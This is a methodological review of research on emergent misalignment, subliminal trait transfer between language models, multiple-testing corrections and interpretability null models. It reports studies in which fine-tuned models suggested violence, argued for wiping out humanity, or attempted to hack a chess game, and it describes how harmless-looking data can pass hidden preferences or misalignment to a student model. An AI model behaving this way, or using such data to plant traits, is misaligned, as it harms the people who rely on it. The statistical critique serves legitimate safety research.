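Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that were not about programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, showed almost none of this behavior.

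The rate of emergent misalignment depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

### Choosing questions after seeing the answers

Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. Choosing questions this way inflates the effect size, partly because some questions show high rates by luck. Suppose a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 6 percent on every one of 48 questions, and a researcher collects ten answers to each. The eight questions with the most misaligned answers will then show a rate of about 18 percent. With 100 answers to each question, that rate would be about 10 percent. In either case, new answers to the chosen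 questions would show a rate of about 6 percent.

Questions also differ in how much misalignment they bring out, and collecting new answers to the same questions doesn't correct for that. A rate of 20 percent can be accurate for eight provocative questions and still be a poor guide to unrelated questions in general, which the word "broad" in the original claim refers to. Preregistration prevents this kind of selection because it fixes the list of questions before anyone has seen an answer. The 6 percent is therefore the better estimate, although it too applies only to the kind of questions Betley and colleagues thought to write.

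In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment on both lists and on 240 new prompts. The table gives average alignment scores, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Questions | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 selected | 84.1 | 95.7 | 11.7 |
| 48 preregistered | 83.4 | 89.9 | 6.5 |
| 240 new | 77.0 | 90.4 | 13.4 |

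The gap on the selected questions is nearly twice the gap on the preregistered ones, as expected if the questions were selected for a large effect. But the model trained on insecure code scored about the same on both lists, and the gap is wider on the selected eight because the control did better on them. The large gap on the 240 new prompts is strong evidence that selection didn't create the effect in GPT-4o. On the eight questions, Schreiber and Goldstein classed 7.5 percent of the answers as misaligned (0.2 percent for the control), well below the original headline rate of 20 percent. A lucky selection of questions, a different training run or a different judge could each explain part of that drop.

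Eight questions are also very few. In the replication, the gap ranged from 2 points on a question about marriage to 32 on "What is your wish?", and two of the eight questions accounted for 60% of the total. Even if the eight were a random sample of possible questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 3 to 23 points, and collecting more answers to each question would not narrow it.

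Some later studies account for this question noise. Nadaf treats each prompt, rather than each answer, as one observation. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares showing a model harmful examples as demonstrations in its prompt with presenting the same examples as documents, and it resamples both the questions and the sets of examples. For sports advice, the difference is 31.6 points, with an interval from 22 to 42. Treating the 640 answers in each condition as independent would have made the interval less than half as wide.

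A fixed list of questions can also miss misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless text in which selecting by sex is normal, such as advice on animal breeding. The models then gave misaligned answers 29 to 51 percent of the time on questions about gender equality, but less than 2 percent of the time on the original eight questions.

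In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The paper averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker. But if distance matters at all, a model's rate of emergent misalignment depends on the set of questions used to measure it.

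### Two training seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested open models. Their 240 prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", with 30 in each of eight categories. Each model completed every prompt three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated the pair with another training seed. They measured the effect as the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, and called an effect consistent if it was statistically significant with both seeds.

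The paper reports consistent emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models, or 17 percent. A model must pass with both seeds to count as consistent, but Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one, so the count should be 2 of 11. Of the other nine models, three passed with one seed and six passed with neither.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
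| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

Each p-value comes from comparing the answers of two finished models, so it applies only to those two checkpoints. For a claim about training on insecure code in general, each pair of runs counts as one observation, as each run did in the Greek study. This gives two observations per model. A t-test on the two DeepSeek-V3.1 effects gives p = 0.11, even though both effects are large.

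Pooling the eleven models gives a better estimate of the spread between seeds. If every model has the same spread, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points, and an average over two seeds must exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B all exceed this threshold, so the pooled analysis finds the effect in four models instead of two. The assumption of equal spread is rough, though. GPT-OSS-20B has unusually noisy results, and its effect of −0.97 also exceeds the threshold, but in the wrong direction.

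One significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the effect depends on the seed, as the label "inconsistent" suggests. If a model's true effect is exactly at the threshold for significance, each run has an even chance of passing, so half of all pairs will split. The runs have to be compared with each other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the difference between the seeds is 0.95 points with a standard error of 1.4, and the two runs are compatible. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors if both runs were equally noisy, which is also unremarkable.

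There is stronger evidence of a difference between seeds for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein class as showing no effect. Its effect was +0.33 with one seed and −0.37 with the other. With the second seed, the model trained on insecure code was significantly better aligned than its control. The two effects are 2.8 standard errors apart (p ≈ 0.005). This evidence is only suggestive, because Llama is the most extreme case among eleven models, judging by the published p-values. Still, a paper that used only one of these seeds could have reported either a nearly significant emergent misalignment effect or a significant improvement in alignment from training on insecure code.

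The p-values also imply that some models had far fewer usable answers than expected. Three completions of each of 240 prompts make 720 answers per model, too many for a standard error as high as 1.1 points. Scores range from 0 to 10, so their standard deviation can't exceed 5, and at least one of the two DeepSeek-V3.1-Base models with seed 100 must have had at most about 45 usable answers. The same is true of GPT-OSS-20B. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded answers marked as code, which probably explains most of the loss. For these models, the failure to find a consistent effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. The exclusions could also bias the comparison if training on insecure code changes which prompts a model answers with code.

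### Model size and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models (the 12 open ones and GPT-4o). Recalculating the correlation from the effects in their per-seed table gives about 0.79. Either way, the correlation depends on four large models. Two of these are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

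The results also suggest a size threshold, because misalignment was consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. That threshold depends on a p-value of 0.051 in the first run of Llama-3.1-70B. This model had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B, at 1.5 points against 1.1, and a slightly lower p-value in that run would have put it on the consistent list.

Training on reckless medical advice gave a stronger correlation with size (0.90) but no threshold, since all 12 open models became misaligned, including the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so this result doesn't contradict a trend that appears only in much larger models. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the effect's discoverers,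 reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

The most practical claim in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is that models learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned, so that stopping early avoids the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout 40 training steps and looked for the last "safe" one in each of the seven runs with a significant effect. On average, these checkpoints had already learned 93 percent of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the evidence is good. With seed 100, the effect stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had learned 93 percent of the task, and then rose sharply. (Misalignment came late compared with learning the task, but only a fifth of the way through training.)

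The definition of "safe" is too generous to noisier models. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the control had a p-value of at least 0.05. By that rule, the fully trained Llama-3.1-70B from seed 100 is safe, though its 95% interval runs from 0 to 2 points and the upper end is well above the effect in Qwen3-235B. A model that gives fewer usable answers has a wider interval, so it is more likely to be counted as safe. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval to lie below some tolerable difference.

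Stopping training early didn't always remove the misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil, 43 to 48 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the control. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed closer to its control.

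With medical advice, no model could learn 90 percent of the task and remain aligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which relied mostly on harmful advice, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment generally increased as the model fitted its training data better. None of the learning schedules they tried produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equally good fit. Early stopping may therefore work for insecure code because code is so different from the test questions.

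### Agreement between AI judges

All these studies use a language model to grade the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4.1-mini regrade 100 of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.63 between the two models, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 2.3 points out of 10, twice the effect in Qwen3-235B.

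Disagreement of that size doesn't invalidate the comparison. If one judge is harsher, the harshness cancels when that judge scores both models, and random errors average out over hundreds of answers. The harder problem is a judge that reacts to something else the training changed, such as a blunter style. Haiku gave nearly identical scores when it graded the same answers again, but that doesn't rule out this kind of bias, because a biased judge can be just as consistent.

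Schreiber and Goldstein tried to check for this by comparing the gap between the two kinds of training under each judge. On the 100 answers, Haiku scored the models trained on insecure code 1.04 points higher than the controls, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them 0.54 higher. Both gaps are the reverse of the main finding, presumably because the sample was chosen to balance high and low scores. The gap has the same direction under both judges, but 100 answers are too few to rule out that changing judges shifts it by a point or so. An effect of 3 or 4 points, as in DeepSeek-V3.1, would remain after such a shift, but the effects of about a third of a point in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct might not.

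Li and colleagues found that human graders agreed with their AI judge about as well as other AI judges did. They graded 200 answers by hand, and their grades had a correlation of 0.60 with the judge's. The judge's average correlation with two other models was also 0.60.

Judges cause more problems when researchers turn their scores into yes-or-no labels. The usual rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) regraded the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, for example on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate at a threshold of 30 depended mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score.

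The direction of an effect is often more robust than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests a training method that reduced emergent misalignment in 98.7 percent of evaluations at a threshold of 20 and 96.0 percent at a threshold of 40. The average reduction, however, rose from 1.6 to 6.7 points. Rates from papers that use different judges or thresholds are therefore hard to compare, but a comparison within one paper can still be sound.

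### Stronger effects from bad advice

Insecure code is a weak way to produce emergent misalignment in open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) report that the most misaligned open model in the original study, a version of Qwen built for coding, gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time and incoherent answers a third of the time. The same data did not make Qwen's ordinary chat model misaligned. They then trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time and were coherent 99 percent of the time. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters.

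Some of that increase may come from overlap between the training data and the questions. One of the eight questions is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice can answer it badly without generalising. But the effect is still large on longer lists that exclude the training subject. On 168 such prompts, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 percent after training on medical advice, 34.5 percent after financial advice and 27.3 percent after sports advice.

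Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the training subject. Seven of the eight models became more misaligned on average. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although they gave more discriminatory answers on the longer test. Each combination was trained once, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

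The format of the data explains part of the difference between code and advice. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code and the insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Putting data into code format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice. They found that about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it permanently, even when they resumed training on bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

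Researchers also need to know how much apparent misalignment comes from training on unusual but harmless data. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Training on unusual answers about bodily functions gave 4.5 percent. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) read the answers their judge had marked as misaligned and found many that did not seem misaligned. A rate of 5 percent after training on insecure code is therefore hard to interpret without a control trained on harmless data, while a rate of 30 percent is well above the rates in these controls.

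### Which part of the original claim stands

The central finding about GPT-4o has held up. Schreiber and Goldstein found the gap between models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code on new questions with a different kind of prompt, so neither the choice of eight questions nor fine-tuning on code in general can explain it. The broader claim that the effects of narrow training on harmful material can spread to unrelated subjects is better supported than it was in 2025, because the evidence now comes from many datasets and several model families.

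The 20 percent figure is not a general rate, and insecure code does not reliably trigger misalignment in open models. The contrast between plain insecure code and the security-course version is also uncertain outside GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues took that contrast as a sign that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on plain insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and training on the security-course version produced them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. These rates come from 400 answers per model to the same eight questions, so they don't establish that the order is reversed. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in how the first training step would shift the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers, but the difference did not appear in the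 model's answers at the end of training.

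## Subliminal learning and the problem of many tests

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. They found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

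Cloud and colleagues trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without the preference, to rule out an effect of number training in general. Students trained on numbers from teachers that loved other animals also rarely named the target animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a further control by Cloud and colleagues, in which shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's replies sharply reduced transmission. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preference also failed to pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

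Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's models but for only four animals in Qwen. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later reported it in Qwen for several more. With a LoRA adapter of the original size, the share of Qwen's answers that named the target animal rose from 9.5 to 39.0 percent for cats and from 1.3 to 10.9 percent for owls.

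### A reproduction in open models

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (September 2026) reran the original code on open models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments. They tested three base models (Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral) and three categories of trait (ten animals, plus actors and politicians). The teachers continued either number lists or sequences of chess moves. With five training seeds per condition, there were about 1,094 runs. They asked each student 50 questions 100 times and compared it with a control student whose teacher had no special preference.

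Transmission was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Number lists transmitted preferences better than chess moves did. In one case, the Qwen control named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 percent. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's favorite animal less often than the control did.

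Van der Weijden and colleagues also report that preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. This result depends partly on their measure, the log-odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the chance of giving it divided by the chance of not giving it, and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the student's odds divided by the control's. The measure magnifies changes in rare answers. A rise from 0.06 to 1 percent has a log-odds ratio of 2.8, while a rise from 50 to 78 percent has one of 1.3. The gap between politicians and animals could partly reflect how rarely the controls named some politicians.

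A drop in valid answers may explain the reversed animals. Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a valid answer only about half the time, compared with 99 percent for the controls. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal. A student that does this will name every animal less often, whatever its preferences.

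The result for Ministral is also hard to interpret, because van der Weijden and colleagues used the same training settings for all three models. Morgulis and Hewitt (*Subliminal Steering*, 2026) found that the original method worked in only one of four open models. When they steered the teacher with a trained vector instead of instructing it in words, preferences also passed from teacher to student in other models, including Llama and Phi. The failure in Ministral is therefore better evidence about this recipe than about whether the model is immune.

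### Five students, one dataset

The confidence intervals in the reproduction are calculated from the spread between the five training seeds, with a multiplier suited to so few runs. But each teacher generated only one dataset, so all five of its students trained on the same 10,000 lists. The intervals therefore leave out the variation between datasets. Another 10,000 lists from the same teacher might have transmitted the preference better or worse.

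Nief and colleagues tested both sources in Qwen and found that the choice of dataset explained most of the variation in transmission and the training seed explained little. Even if the two sources had equal variance, a 95% interval calculated from training seeds alone would miss the long-run average over fresh datasets about 32% of the time. If datasets had three times the variance of seeds, it would miss about 53% of the time.

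Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this error pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. For a claim about what a panda-loving teacher transmits, five students trained on the same dataset are closer to one observation than to five. The problem is smaller for a claim about all the traits together, because each trait had its own dataset and chance differences between the datasets partly average out.

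### Correcting for many tests

Van der Weijden and colleagues, like Cloud and colleagues before them, did not correct for having tested many animals and people. The usual reason for correcting is that false positives accumulate. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no effect is real, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. (The same arithmetic once produced apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon.)

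The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher reports as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/12. Every result up to that rank counts as significant.

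Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) compared two programs that judge whether product reviews are positive, using 12 combinations of training and testing product types. The p-values below come from their paper, *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes Bonferroni (0.0042) | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |
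| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.0167 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0208 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0038 | 0.0250 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0119 | 0.0292 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0180 | 0.0333 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0186 | 0.0375 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0268 | 0.0417 | No | Yes |
| 11 | 0.4823 | 0.0458 | No | No |
| 12 | 0.9507 | 0.0500 | No | No |

Without correction, ten results are significant. Bonferroni keeps six of them. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all ten because so many small p-values together are evidence that most of the effects are real. If only one of the twelve p-values had been below 0.05, say 0.03, neither method would have kept that result. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is uncertain here because the pairings share products.

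Dror and colleagues recommend the Holm procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni, for identifying which datasets show an effect. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer results, though here it also keeps six.

### Counting the datasets where an effect holds

Researchers often care less about which datasets show an effect than about how many do. Dror and colleagues' replicability analysis estimates a lower limit for that number. To test whether an effect holds on at least u of N datasets, it sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether the rest could plausibly have arisen with no effect on any of those datasets. If the datasets are independent, Fisher's method combines the remaining p-values into one:

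p = P(χ² ≥ −2 Σ ln pᵢ)

The sum covers the remaining p-values, and the chi-square distribution has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The estimate is the largest u for which this combined p-value, and the one for every smaller u, is at most 0.05.

One of their examples compares two parsers (programs that work out the grammar of a sentence), Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two differences were significant, with p-values of 0.0046 and 0.0376. The other five p-values were 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. After a Bonferroni correction, only the first difference remains significant. To test whether Mate is better on at least five genres, the analysis combines the three largest p-values and gets 0.045. For at least six, it combines the two largest and gets 0.083. So, with 95 percent confidence, Mate is better on at least five of the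 seven genres, although the method can't identify which five.

Fisher's method can produce many false positives when datasets are related. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real effects, two thirds in correlated groups. Fisher's method found an effect on at least one dataset in 23 percent of the simulations, compared with 5 percent for a version that uses Bonferroni and 94 percent for simply counting significant results.

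The results for different animals in the reproduction are also related, because a model that names pandas more often must name something else less often. The Bonferroni version would therefore be safer for counting how many animal preferences pass from teacher to student.

### When the pattern is the better test

Van der Weijden and colleagues explain that their claim is about whether transmission occurs broadly, and that they treat each animal or person as one replication. That is a good reason not to use Bonferroni for the general claim, since one false positive can't create a broad pattern, but the pattern still needs its own test. At least three of the ten animals moved the wrong way in Qwen, and ten tosses of a fair coin split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The direction of the changes is therefore weak evidence of transmission for the animals. The case for transmission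 depends on the size of some of the increases and on the other categories.

A paper needs to correct for multiple tests when it singles out individual cases, for example by saying that pandas transmit and elephants reverse. Ten animals, three models and two tasks make 60 comparisons. Even with accurate intervals, about three would be significant by chance, and the number could be considerably higher because the intervals leave out variation between datasets. The reproduction includes a warning against reading any one animal's interval as a separate significant result. A pattern across animals is convincing only if researchers report every animal they tried.

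Preferences for some animals may fail to transmit for a systematic reason. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested 16 animals and found that a preference transmitted more easily when steering the model with a single vector could produce it. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on Qwen's answers and the preference did not transmit. Averaging over all the animals would hide this difference.

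Tang and colleagues tested the pattern using thousands of runs on small open models with many different training settings. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, then shuffled the runs between the two groups 20,000 times to see how large this count would be by chance. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in different orders, 5,010 students beat every control, compared with a 95th percentile of 586 in the shuffled data. So a shared base model is not necessary for the effect, contrary to what the original experiments suggested, but the effect was much larger with one. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model and 0.8 points for the mismatched pairs.

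A consistent pattern can still leave the interpretation open. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number lists and found that 53 of 56 came to represent unrelated images as slightly closer to the teacher's favourite thing. Some students shared a trait, but for at least 29 of the 32 traits, every student with that trait showed the shift. Fair coin tosses would give 29 or more heads out of 32 about once in 800,000 tries. Yet the same shift appeared when the teacher hated the thing. In text, students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. For cats, at least, the topic seems to pass on more reliably than the preference. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson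 rarely named them as favourites.

A single large effect with good controls doesn't need a correction for multiple tests or a pattern of results to support it. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher they had steered to cheat at chess. These students tried to hack the game in 58.3 percent of episodes, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3 percent.

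### Choices that no paper counts

Corrections work only if researchers know how many tests they ran. Suppose someone looks for an effect in ten layers of a model, with two metrics and three checkpoints, and reports the clearest result. That makes 60 possible comparisons. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a 0.05 threshold would be 95 percent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the effective number of tests is smaller, but it is still well above the one that appears in the paper.

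Gelman and Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. It can arise even if the researcher performs only one test. A researcher who sees a promising difference in layer 12 and tests only that layer would have tested another layer if the data had been different. The p-value doesn't account for the other tests the researcher might have run.

Nief and colleagues' results show how much such choices can matter. When both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the share of answers naming the target was 39.0 percent for cats and 20.8 percent for wolves. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the shares were 0.6 and 97.9 percent. A paper that tested only cats could have reached the opposite conclusion about which prompt helps from one that tested only wolves. For four animals, Nief and colleagues report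 every combination of three training prompts, three test prompts and eight adapter sizes. Because they report all 288 results, readers can calculate that about 14 would be significant by chance at the 5 percent level if there were no real effects.

Krishnamachari recommends preregistering the metrics and cut-offs as well as reporting every configuration. Researchers can also make their choices on separate data, as Blank and colleagues did when they used a held-out set to pick the best layer for their steering tests. Stating a prediction helps too. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of a preference, but they transmitted it more strongly for every animal except the panda. The paper offers an explanation, and because it reports the failed prediction, readers know that the explanation came after the result and needs a new test.

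None of these remedies helps if a whole study depends on one unexamined setting. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments and found that transmission peaked at an intermediate adapter size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. But they had compared all the adapter sizes at one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the peak vanished and the smallest adapters transmitted most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the fully fine-tuned student.

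For each adapter size, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transmission, which biases every result upwards. They did the same for full fine-tuning, so this bias can't plausibly explain a gap of 84 points. They also examined the trend with learning rates chosen by a measure unrelated to the preference. The results also depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transmitted the preference strongly too, and the differences between adapter sizes nearly disappeared.

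## Sparse autoencoder scores and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the huge number of spots it tested, and it found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025; on the ICML 2026 programme) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem with deeper causes. Its equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and several other methods produced plausible explanations of such networks.

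### A probe on an untrained network

BERT, an older language model, turns each word of a text into a list of activations. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a simple probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probe did better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

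Correcting for multiple tests would remove the salmon result but probably not the random-network result. A random network starts with an arbitrary vector for each word, but uses the same one every time the word appears. The average over a sentence therefore carries traces of its words, and a probe can learn that traces of "wonderful" go with positive reviews. Adding more reviews would make the result more statistically significant. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

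Chance is therefore the wrong null model for a claim about learning. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many random copies, all analysed in the same way. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

They tried this with 1,000 review sentences and 20 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. They also trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. On this task, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against guessing.

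With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

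What researchers randomise also matters. In another test, Méloux and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from their names. They kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, so this null model isolates what the layers add. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

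### How researchers train and score autoencoders

A layer of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model represents each word as a vector x of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values z, perhaps 73,728 of them, nearly all zero. Its decoder holds one direction d for each feature and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

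‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

over activations from a large body of text. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty keeps most feature values at zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest values. The TopK design, for example, keeps a fixed number for each word.

This formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope meaning will emerge anyway because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. If the hypothesis is right, the best sparse reconstruction might use the network's own concepts. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so researchers rely on proxy benchmarks, which are scores used in place of the property they care about.

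Reconstruction is usually measured as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always outputting the average activation. Sparsity is the number of features active at once. For an automated interpretability rating, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the rating is how often it is right. SAEBench, the most widely used suite, adds several tests. Sparse probing measures how well a few features can identify a topic or language. RAVEL tests whether changing features can change the studied model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others, such as which language Parisians speak.

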